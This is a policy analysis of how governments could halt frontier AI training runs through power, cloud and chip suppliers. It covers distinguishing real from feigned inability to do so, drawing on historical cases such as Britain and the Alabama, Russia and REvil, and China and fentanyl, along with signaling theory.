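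The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes to the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" in a war or an electricity emergency. The Energy Department has used this power almost entirely to keep electricity flowing, though a lawyer could argue that it also covers an order to stop delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led to orders, 23 of them involving hurricanes, heat waves or other bad weather.

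The D.C. Circuit weakened the argument in September 2026 by striking down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. It held that the statute covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the department. A dangerous training run isn't normally a risk to the grid. Officials might have a case if a model had begun attacking power stations, but not if they only wanted to comply with an agreement with China.

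The Department of Energy has already used section 202(c) on data centers, though it didn't shut them down. On May 18, 2026, during a heat wave, its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., require data centers to switch on their backup generators as a last resort. The order lasted three days and exempted hospitals, emergency services and similar users. It was meant to leave more of the grid's power for homes by having data centers use their own, so a lab could have continued a training run throughout.

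States regulate local utilities, and Texas has gone further than most. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to be able to cut off large customers connected after 2025 when the grid is so short of power that the operator has to disconnect homes and businesses. Before a shortage becomes that severe, the operator can tell sites of 75 megawatts or more that have enough backup generation either to use it or to reduce their demand.

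In July 2026, state regulators applied the law to a 260-megawatt data center that the developer Crusoe was planning with Google next to a wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the site must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. If necessary, the utility can open a physical breaker to cut the power, Utility Dive reports. Crusoe objected that sudden shutdowns could damage its servers and lose data. The regulators replied, in effect, that the company had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection.

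Texas has the equipment and procedures to turn off a large AI site in half an hour, but its officials may use them only to protect the grid. A governor who ordered a disconnection to stop a training run would be acting outside the law that permits these shutoffs. A utility that obeyed might also breach its duty to serve customers who pay their bills.

State officials have more freedom with data centers that aren't connected to the grid yet. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the Texas grid, and the grid operator postponed the next stage of its connection process the same day. Abbott wanted information about water, power and ownership, and had no plan to halt AI. Still, a state could probably find a reason to delay new sites for a few months.

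Labs are also becoming less dependent on the grid. Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas generators will supply about 25% of the power for Anthropic's contracted sites. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says the company has taken over orders for another 1.7 gigawatts of generators. The wider site in the Texas case includes 933 megawatts of gas turbines that won't connect to the grid. To stop a site like that, officials would have to cut off its gas or send someone to turn off the generators. Power companies' control over AI will therefore probably weaken over the next few years.

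### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a lab rents a data center with one gigawatt of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power needed for each Nvidia GB200 chip at about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The site could run roughly 478,000 of these chips, or perhaps closer to 400,000 if the gigawatt also had to cover cooling. The 478,000 chips would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, which is roughly all the computing Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

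If its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in training, a site this size would do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. Several laws and bills use that number to define a frontier model. Officials who waited for a monthly report could learn about a prohibited run four weeks after it had passed the limit.

Now suppose the lab is 30 days into a 90-day pretraining run when the government acts, and that the cut stays in place.

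| What the government cuts | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | The run has stopped, unless backup generators are keeping it going | Still stopped, unless the site has its own gas supply | The site has missed the rest of this run and about three more, unless the operator has installed generators |
| The lab's cloud account | The run has stopped | Still stopped here, though the lab may have resumed it with another provider | The lab has had time to lease a site from a company the order doesn't cover |
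| New chips | No effect | Almost no effect | The lab has finished this run and up to three more of the same size, but can't attempt a much larger one |

A one-day power or cloud cut would barely delay a lab. The lab would lose that day and perhaps some hours of work, then resume training from the last saved copy of the model. Labs save copies throughout training because hardware often fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

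Those saved copies could also let a lab get around a longer cut. If it had access to one, it could send the copy over the internet to another data center and continue the run there. Continuing at the same speed would take hundreds of thousands of unused chips, which few companies have, but the lab could continue more slowly with fewer. To make a month-long halt hold, a government would have to cover the lab's other sites and forbid it to move the run.

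For a short halt, the cloud provider is probably the best place to act, because it can stop a training job without disrupting service to customers. Cutting the power is a useful fallback if the provider refuses. Cutting chip supplies makes sense only for a halt of a year or more, and only if the government also limits what labs do with the chips they already have.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

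No government has tried to halt a frontier lab through its cloud, chip or power suppliers, but China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a fairly close precedent. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers around the clock to process transactions in return for new coins, which, like AI training, takes a great deal of electricity. A committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on May 21, and provincial officials enforced it partly through the power supply. In June, for example, Sichuan told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days.

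Cambridge's estimate of China's share of world mining fell to zero in July, returned to about a fifth by September and was still about 21% in January 2022. The university's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from a sample of several large mining pools, which are groups of miners that combine their computing and share the rewards. The pools told the center where their members' internet connections appeared to be.

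The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong, because miners can make their connections appear to come from another country. Some of the apparent recovery in September may therefore have come from miners who stopped hiding their location. The pools in the sample also accounted for less than half of world mining, so Chinese miners in other pools could have behaved differently.

A separate measure shows that the ban did turn off many machines. Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from how quickly it processes transactions, without knowing where the miners are. That total fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July, then recovered by about the end of the year as miners shipped their machines abroad and others expanded. The United States' share roughly doubled, from 17% in April to 35% in August.

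China shut down much of its cryptocurrency mining industry within about two months. Some mining continued there, and the shutdown had little lasting effect on mining worldwide.

Frontier AI training is much harder to split up and hide than cryptocurrency mining, because a training run normally needs tens or hundreds of thousands of closely connected chips. A miner can run a few machines in a warehouse beside a small dam, because they don't need to exchange much data with anyone else's. AI labs also have well-known executives and thousands of employees, any of whom might reveal a secret run.

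China's ban on Bitcoin mining is good evidence that a determined government can shut down large computing sites quickly. It offers little evidence about whether a government would do this to an industry it wanted to keep, because Beijing was happy to see the miners leave. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want its best AI lab to move to the Gulf, and a rival would gain nothing from a halt if the same training continued there.

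### Smaller and hidden sites

The miners who stayed operated in secret, and some researchers think AI developers could do the same. A new technique lets computers in many places train one model together over ordinary internet connections. Each site trains its own copy for a while, and the sites then average their results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that uses only small groups of computers, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, which is below the registration threshold in any current proposal.

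Rahman found that a developer could evade a limit of 10²⁴ operations with $1.6 million of hardware, and one of 10²⁵ with $31 million. Reaching 10²⁶ would take $3.8 billion and 4,706 separate sites. Each site would also have too little memory for a large model, so after up to two years of work, the developer would have a model only about as good as an ordinary run could produce with a fifth of the computing.

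These numbers come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and the technique is improving. Based on them, distributed training seems to be a real threat to a strict international limit on small models, but a poor way for OpenAI or Anthropic to stay at the frontier during a halt. Rahman recommends tracking chips, investigating companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring registration of computers with large memory as well as high speed.

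A lab could also hide one medium-sized site. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. At the same 40% efficiency as the one-gigawatt site, 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to do 10²⁶ operations. A hidden site of that size would therefore be of little use for a large pretraining run during a six-week halt, but researchers could use it to test a lot of new ideas.

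Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that shutting down a known site is reliable, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, and that the weak part of enforcement is finding unknown sites. Finding them is less of a problem for a government dealing with its own labs than for a foreign inspector. The US government can ask Amazon and Microsoft where their data centers are, subpoena their records and question their staff. If it says it can't find the computers its labs use for their largest runs, a rival government should question whether it has searched thoroughly.

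## Inability and unwillingness: definitions and past cases

Officials who have never looked for the computers their labs use can truthfully say they don't know where all those computers are. But calling this inability would be odd, because they could start looking tomorrow. A rival government needs definitions that separate obstacles a government can't remove from those it has chosen to leave in place.

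### Four kinds of government

A government is able to carry out a halt if it has both legal authority and practical capacity, and willing if it has the political will. Combining the two gives four cases:

| | Willing to halt | Unwilling to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Able to halt | It can agree to a halt and carry it out | "We can't" is false |
| Unable to halt | "We can't" is true, and outside help might make a deal possible | "We can't" is true, but help would change nothing |

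A government that is both unable and unwilling to halt its labs may be the hardest to deal with, because its officials can truthfully say they are unable to and not mention that they are also unwilling. A rival government could spend a year helping them draft a law and train inspectors, and then discover that they never meant to use either.

A government can also be capable of one kind of halt but not another. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take models off the market for a few weeks, but it has no comparably tested way to stop training runs for a year.

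### Obstacles a government made itself

Governments sometimes give up the power to act by repealing it, letting it lapse, or leaving the responsible agency without enough staff to use it. The US government has recently done or risked all three. Trump rescinded the order that made labs report their training runs, the main powers in the Defense Production Act are days from expiring, and Congress may refuse the Bureau of Industry and Security the extra money it wants for enforcing export controls.

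A president can also appear to limit his own authority. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters, quotes Sacks as saying that Trump's June order on frontier models "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. An American negotiator could present this to Beijing as a legal bar, but it would be a poor excuse because the order only declines to authorize licensing, and a president can replace his own order at any time.

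Obstacles like these can be judged by how long they would take to remove and who would have to agree. Trump could restore the reporting rule's legal basis on his own in a day, as long as the Defense Production Act is in force. Hiring inspectors would take months and need money from Congress. Congress could revive a lapsed statute within days, or refuse to. If officials can restore a power on their own before a proposed halt is due to begin, they are unwilling rather than unable. If they need someone else's consent, the president may be unable to act, but the United States as a whole is still able.

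A government's motive for giving up a power matters less than its willingness to restore it. Nothing suggests that Trump rescinded the reporting order to have an excuse to offer Beijing, but a rival would learn more by asking him to reinstate it than by studying his motive.

### Law, staff and votes

When officials say they can't halt a lab, they may mean that no law allows it, that no agency could do it, or that they would lose the next election if they did.

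A government that says it cannot halt a lab may mean that no law allows it or that no agency has the practical capacity to do it. Foreign lawyers can check the legal claim fairly well in the United States, where statutes and court rulings are public, although often nobody knows what a judge would decide. The claim about capacity is harder to check from abroad. More money or foreign help might fix a lack of capacity, but seldom quickly.

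Officials who say "It would cost us the next election" are normally unwilling to act rather than unable, since they could issue an order but fear the consequences. In May 2026, for example, Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to postpone an executive order on AI oversight. Their lobbying may have affected the timing and perhaps the content, but the president still had the power to sign such an order, and he signed one on June 2.

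Political damage can make a leader truly unable to sustain a halt if someone else has the power to undo it and will use it. A prime minister whose coalition partners would bring down the government within days can't promise a year-long halt. Neither can a president with six months left in office whose likely successor has promised to lift it. The president could still carry out a six-week halt, and perhaps the prime minister could too.

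An American president in the middle of a term has a weaker excuse. He stays in office even if voters hate the halt, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it over his veto. If he says a halt would make his party lose the next election, he may be right, but that is a reason he is unwilling to order one.

### Why a government might want to look weak

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would then cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

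Schelling thought that legislatures could do the same for governments. If a statute fixes the negotiators' position, and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it, the other side has to work within that position. A president could likewise tell Beijing that Congress won't pass a halt law this year, so a voluntary slowdown is the most he can offer.

The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and each then needs approval at home from a legislature, a party or powerful interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win that approval a country's "win-set". Leaders can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

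Suppose Beijing would accept a joint halt of two to twelve months on large training runs, and the president would privately accept up to nine. If Congress would approve no more than three months, the two sides have to settle on two or three. This would suit a president who preferred a short halt anyway. But if Congress would approve only one month, there is no deal, even though both leaders want one. A small win-set can therefore improve a country's terms or prevent an agreement.

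Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the promise approved at home. An unwilling government has reason to present its defection as involuntary.

It isn't clear how well it works in practice for leaders to tie their own hands deliberately. They generally prefer to keep their options open. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), in which Putnam and other scholars examined a range of negotiations, found that leaders seldom used this tactic and that it seldom helped when they did.

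Schelling's buyer wins because the seller would still rather sell at a low price than not sell. In the case of AI, claiming that it can't halt its labs would get Washington a better deal only if Beijing preferred a halt that restricted its labs more than America's to no halt at all. Beijing might, if it feared an accident more than falling behind. Otherwise, it would probably reply that it can't stop its labs either, and both countries would keep developing AI.

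### An invitation to act in one's place

A government that says it cannot stop a threat also gives others a reason to act themselves. The United States and some of its allies argue that a state may use force in self-defense against an armed group in another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on this argument when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in September 2014. Many governments and lawyers reject the argument. Under it, proving inability does not protect a government, because either inability or unwillingness is enough to justify force.

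Because an AI lab is not an armed group, other states are more likely to respond with hacking, sabotage and pressure on suppliers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage an AI project that threatened them. If American officials told Beijing that they had no control over Anthropic, Chinese intelligence officers could argue for disabling the company's data centers on the grounds that complaining to Washington would be pointless. Claiming to have no control may therefore be dangerous, especially if the claim is false.

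### Britain and the *Alabama*

In each of the following cases, a government gave a reason for not acting and later acted. The cases show what a doubtful claim looks like, but they can't show how often governments' reasons are genuine, because a government that was truly unable to act would probably never have done so, and so would not be among them. For many years, for example, Lebanon's governments could not have disarmed Hezbollah, which was stronger than the national army.

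Britain declared itself neutral in the American Civil War in May 1861. Its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it a crime to equip or arm a ship in Britain for use against a friendly country. Lawyers advised Confederate agents that they could have an unarmed ship built in Britain and arm it elsewhere. The Laird shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for them on this plan.

Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, complained about the *Alabama* in June 1862. British officials replied that they lacked the evidence to seize it under the Act. The papers were left for days with a government lawyer who had fallen seriously ill. His colleagues decided on July 29 that the evidence was sufficient, but the ship left that day. It took on its guns in the Azores and then captured more than 60 American ships.

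The British claim that the law was too weak had some merit. In April 1863, the government seized another suspected Confederate ship, the *Alexandra*, but a jury ruled against the government in June. But ministers could have asked Parliament for a stronger law. In February 1863, Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, told Adams that the cabinet considered the existing law sufficient, although proof was hard to get.

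In September 1863, Russell stopped two much more dangerous ships from leaving the Laird yard, both ironclads built to ram other vessels. He told the prime minister that the solicitor general supported this as a matter of policy, though not of strict law. The government later bought both ships for the Royal Navy. Parliament had not changed the Act, but the Union was now winning the war, and the ironclads could have broken its blockade. Adams warned that letting them go would mean war, without knowing that Russell had already ordered them stopped.

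Britain therefore acted about 13 months after saying it couldn't, under the same law. The legal difficulty was real, but ministers found a way around it once inaction became riskier than a lawsuit.

Parliament did not give ministers a clear power to detain suspicious ships until August 1870, eight years after the *Alabama* sailed. It acted only about three weeks after the Franco-Prussian War broke out and made Britain a neutral again. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They did not accept Britain's weak domestic law as an excuse, and international law still would not.

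### Russia and REvil

REvil was a Russian-speaking criminal group that appeared in April 2019 and broke into companies' computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. In July 2021, it attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses.

Russia never quite said that it couldn't stop such groups. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin said of other Russians accused by the United States that Russia couldn't prosecute people who hadn't broken Russian law. REvil's software was designed to skip computers set to Russian, so the group had few victims in Russia. But Russia's criminal code already covered malicious software. After Biden pressed Putin about ransomware on July 9, 2021, the Kremlin complained of a lack of information, saying that American agencies had sent no requests for help in the past month.

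On January 14, 2022, the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members and seized cash and 20 luxury cars. It said it had acted at the United States' request. The announcement came about six months after Biden's call and nearly three years after REvil appeared.

Six months is not a long time for a criminal investigation, and American information may have helped identify the suspects, but this doesn't explain Russia's earlier years of inaction. The raids came as Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, so Putin may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose in a confrontation. Cooperation on ransomware collapsed after he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian courts did convict some of the group, and sentenced four members to prison terms of up to six years in October 2024.

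Russia seems to have been able but unwilling to act against the ransomware group REvil, then briefly willing. Its law and police stayed much the same throughout, while its relations with Washington changed. According to Reuters, American agencies and foreign partners had already hacked REvil and forced it offline in October 2021, three months before Russia arrested members of the group.

### China and fentanyl

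Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and in the 2010s much of the supply came from China. Chinese regulators added new drugs to the list of controlled substances one at a time, after assessing the harms of each. By early 2019, they had listed 25 fentanyl substances, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that wasn't on the list. American officials wanted China to control the whole class at once.

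China's position rested partly on legal procedure and partly on disagreement about blame. Its officials said that they already controlled more fentanyl variants than the United Nations required, and that Americans should reduce their own demand. The procedure did slow action against each new variant, but it turned out to be easy to change. Xi promised to control the whole class of drugs when he met Trump on December 1, 2018, during a trade war, and three Chinese agencies announced the change on April 1, 2019. It took effect on May 1, five months after the promise, without a new statute.

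Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell sharply. Chinese suppliers increasingly sold precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to Mexican gangs that produced the drug themselves. American deaths involving synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from about 36,000 to about 71,000, although Chinese suppliers were only one cause.

Beijing clearly had the authority, since it used it within months of deciding to. Its capacity is harder to judge. Many precursors have legitimate uses, and China has a huge chemical industry, so some of the trade would continue even if officials tried hard to stop it. But Beijing has also withdrawn its help deliberately, suspending counternarcotics talks in August 2022 to protest the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. The United States was still asking China to restrict precursors when Xi visited Washington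 in September 2026, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

A halt that named only large pretraining runs could go the same way, with labs moving their computing and staff into smaller-scale research.

### Washington in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown and for negotiations to include China. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the call. Trump could have responded that the American government lacked the power to slow the industry down, but he said nearly the opposite.

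Speaking to reporters in Ireland on September 13, Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" but conceded that some regulation was needed: "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He was presumably referring to the June export order.

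The United States was therefore able but unwilling, according to its own president. His account doesn't prove what the law allows, because he was arguing that new rules were unnecessary and so had a reason to exaggerate what existing rules allow. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* describes him as referring to powers to regulate and prosecute AI companies, but prosecutors normally act after a crime, and he didn't claim that he could stop a training run before anything had gone wrong. Still, his reasons for refusing were competition with China and doubts about the danger, not a lack of power.

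Trump would also have struggled to blame voters for a decision not to restrain the labs. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) noted that the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act because the public was turning against AI and data centers. A halt also carried political risk, since an industry slowdown might have hurt the economy and the stock market, but the election gave him at least as much reason to restrain the labs as to leave them alone.

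Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a different answer the day Trump spoke in Ireland. He told the labs they were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", but he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a Bloomberg interview reported by Phoenix News, he added that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't bargain over it. He supported transparency rules and independent audits.

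Two days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and said that Trump would set the policy. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) nonetheless called his remarks the first public indication of the administration's view, so Reuters apparently didn't count Sacks's posts as official. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes a similar view to the whole administration.

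Their suspicion is partly reasonable, because established companies do sometimes use safety rules to keep out competitors, and an agreement among the largest labs would deserve close scrutiny. Sacks was also right that any lab can slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown. But Amodei argued that one company slowing down would not be enough, and antitrust law makes it risky for several to slow down together. Even the subscribers who sued four labs over an alleged slowdown agreement said they didn't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

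The president can approve a joint pause under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, so officials who refused to use that power and then blamed antitrust law would be unwilling, not unable.

Other governments didn't claim inability in September either. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Governments usually say "not an option" about things they have decided against, though the phrase may sound like a claim of inability.

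Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing could use it to ask for a halt. If American officials replied that they had no power over their labs, their Chinese counterparts could quote Trump's post and ask what had changed. A court ruling against the government or the expiry of the Defense Production Act would be a serious answer, although if the Act had expired, Beijing could reasonably ask whether the president had tried to get it renewed.

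## Signals that separate real from feigned inability

Trump made the American position in September fairly easy to judge by announcing that he had the power to halt the labs. A more careful government would say it couldn't stop them, and its rival would see the labs carry on as before whether or not the claim was true. Waiting wouldn't help, because an unable government and an unwilling one can both do nothing for years. The rival needs to see the government take a step that a government feigning inability would avoid, which economists and political scientists call a costly signal.

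### Why a pretender has to pay more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) developed the idea for employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the first group 1, in money and effort, and the second group only 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

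If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get it. More productive workers spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they get the education, and the employer can tell the groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works. The employer learns nothing from a lower requirement, because everyone meets it, or from a higher one, because nobody does.

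A signal that is hard to send is therefore useless if it is equally hard for everyone. Spence adds that a signal of the right size may not exist. If workers could get education only in blocks of one or three units, one would be so easy that both groups would get it, and three would be too much for anyone. Governments discussing a halt may have the same problem. A speech is too easy to give, and opening every data center to a foreign power may be too much even for a government that wants a deal.

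Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to send costly signals to other states. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the government pays and whether the amount depends on what it does later:

- Sunk costs. The government pays now, whatever it does later, as when it mobilizes troops.
- Tied hands. The government pays later, but only if it breaks its word. A leader who makes a public commitment risks audience costs, meaning a loss of support at home for backing down.
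- Installment costs. The government pays later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs. The government pays now but recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they make a threatened war less costly to fight.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, match these mechanisms to AI policies. A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands. Licensing rules and testing facilities are sunk costs, tools that account for chip use in data centers are installment costs, and investments in more interpretable models are reducible costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a government and its companies can send a powerful signal by acting together. They can also contradict each other. If Washington said it couldn't halt Anthropic,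 and Anthropic said it would obey an order, Beijing would have good reason to doubt Washington.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more skeptical about some of these mechanisms. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. They conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive government gains even more from being trusted than a peaceful one does and would willingly bear them. A government that pretends it can't halt its labs has a similar motive, since the labs can keep training for as long as its rival believes the claim.

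### Whether observers respond as the theory predicts

Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied which kind of cost the threat carried for X and whether that cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

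| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Expensive signals were more convincing than free ones for every type of cost except installment costs, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Cheap signals were more convincing than free ones only when the costs were reducible. A cheap signal may therefore gain a government nothing, unless it can recover the cost by keeping its word.

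The four rows aren't fully comparable. At zero cost, the four descriptions mean the same thing, yet the ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected people's answers. The changes within each row are better evidence than the differences between rows.

Earlier experiments gave the theory less support. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), participants played the two sides of a dispute. Those with more reason to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to back down after seeing it. About half of the players who received a threat that was free to send still backed down. A false "we can't" may therefore convince some people even when the speaker gives up nothing to say it.

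In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested whether outsiders expect a leader to lose approval at home for backing down from a threat. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 people in the United States about an invented country in a dispute over an American military base. When its leader made a threat and backed down, the share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was about the same for a democracy (27.1 points) as for a dictatorship (30.0). A public promise might therefore bind Xi about as well as it would bind an American president.

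All these experiments concern threats of war, and the participants were mostly ordinary Americans rather than Chinese intelligence analysts. Quek cites a study in which political elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, which slightly eases the concern about participants. But a government that says "we want this halt and can't deliver it" is trying to reassure its rival, not threaten it. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because the available signals often leave even an honest government more vulnerable.

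### A worked example

Suppose a government gains 10 if its rival believes it is willing but unable to halt its labs, perhaps because the rival then offers help instead of retaliating. To be believed, it must admit foreign inspectors and ask its legislature for the power to halt labs. These steps reduce the payoff by 4 for a truly unable government and by 15 for a pretender.

A government that truly can't halt its labs nets 10 − 4 = 6 by sending the signal, so it sends it. A government feigning inability would net 10 − 15 = −5, so it stays silent and gets 0. A rival that sees the signal can therefore believe the claim of inability.

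The pretender's expected loss is higher because its request might be granted. Both governments lose 4 in political effort and embarrassment. If the pretender would lose a further 22 from a halt, and its request has an even chance of leading to one, its expected loss is 4 + 11 = 15. If the legislature will almost certainly refuse, with less than one chance in five of a halt, the expected loss falls to about 8.

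At 8, a pretender would net 10 − 8 = 2 by sending the signal if the rival believed every government that sent it. Pretenders would therefore send it too, and the rival could no longer believe every government that did.

The rival can still learn something from a signal that pretenders sometimes fake. Suppose the rival initially thinks a government is equally likely to be honest or pretending, and that being believed is worth 10 times the rival's confidence in its honesty, so 80% confidence is worth 8. Pretenders will then fake the signal a quarter of the time, which lowers the confidence of a rival who sees it to 80%, the point at which faking gains them nothing. One in five governments that send the signal is pretending, and an honest government's net gain falls from 6 to 4. But if the rival had started out more than 80% confident, every pretender would send the signal, and the rival would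 learn nothing from it.

The signal can also fail when a pretender gains too much from being believed. If extra months of training raised that gain to 16, losing 15 to send the signal wouldn't deter the pretender.

A government that is both unable and unwilling to halt its labs also has reason to fear gaining that power, so its potential loss from sending the signal is closer to that of a government feigning inability. The signal therefore mainly shows whether a government is willing to halt. That is nearly enough for the rival, because a government both willing and able could just agree to the halt.

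### When the signal is noisy

Real governments are less predictable. An honest president may avoid asking Congress because he fears losing the vote, while one who is feigning inability may ask, betting that the request will fail. The rival can still learn something by using Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief.

Suppose 100 governments claim they cannot halt their own AI labs, and 40 are honest while 60 are pretending. If 70% of the honest governments and 20% of the pretenders send the signal, the senders are 28 honest governments and 12 pretenders. A rival that sees the signal should therefore raise its belief in the claim from 40% to 70%. Of the 60 governments that don't send the signal, only 12 are honest, so a rival that doesn't see it should lower its belief to 20%.

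A second signal with the same error rates would raise the belief from 70% to about 89% if it were independent of the first. Often it won't be, because a president who would propose a bill for show might well ask for an enforcement budget for show too.

### Signals Washington and Beijing could send

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. The candidate signals rank roughly as follows, judged mainly by fakeability.

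| Signal | Easiest way to fake it | Value from Washington | Value from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using existing powers up to their limit | Issue an order that is meant to fail | High | High |
| Accepting outside inspection | Show only selected sites | High if inspectors choose the sites | High if inspectors choose the sites |
| Penalties that fall due on failure | Agree to easy targets or small sums | Potentially high, but untested | Potentially high, but untested |
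| Sharing data on computing | Leave some chips out | Medium | Medium to low |
| Seeking new powers | Back a bill that can't pass | Medium | Low |
| Funding enforcement | Give the new staff other work | Low | Low |

Washington's best first step is to use its existing powers. Trump could restore the reporting rule for training runs, or approve a joint pause under section 708 if the labs agreed to one. A willing president could do both fairly easily. The reporting rule would also take away an unwilling president's excuse that he doesn't know what the labs are training.

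A president who only pretends to want a halt could order one on a weak legal theory, give no reasons, and blame the judge who strikes it down. A rival government can judge his intent by what he does next, because a president who wanted the halt would appeal and try a narrower order in the meantime.

Beijing has no independent court to blame if it fails to halt its labs. It could show that it was using its powers fully by giving every leading lab the same public order and sending central inspectors to check compliance. But it could also privately tell the labs to ignore the order, so a rival government would still want some evidence from the data centers.

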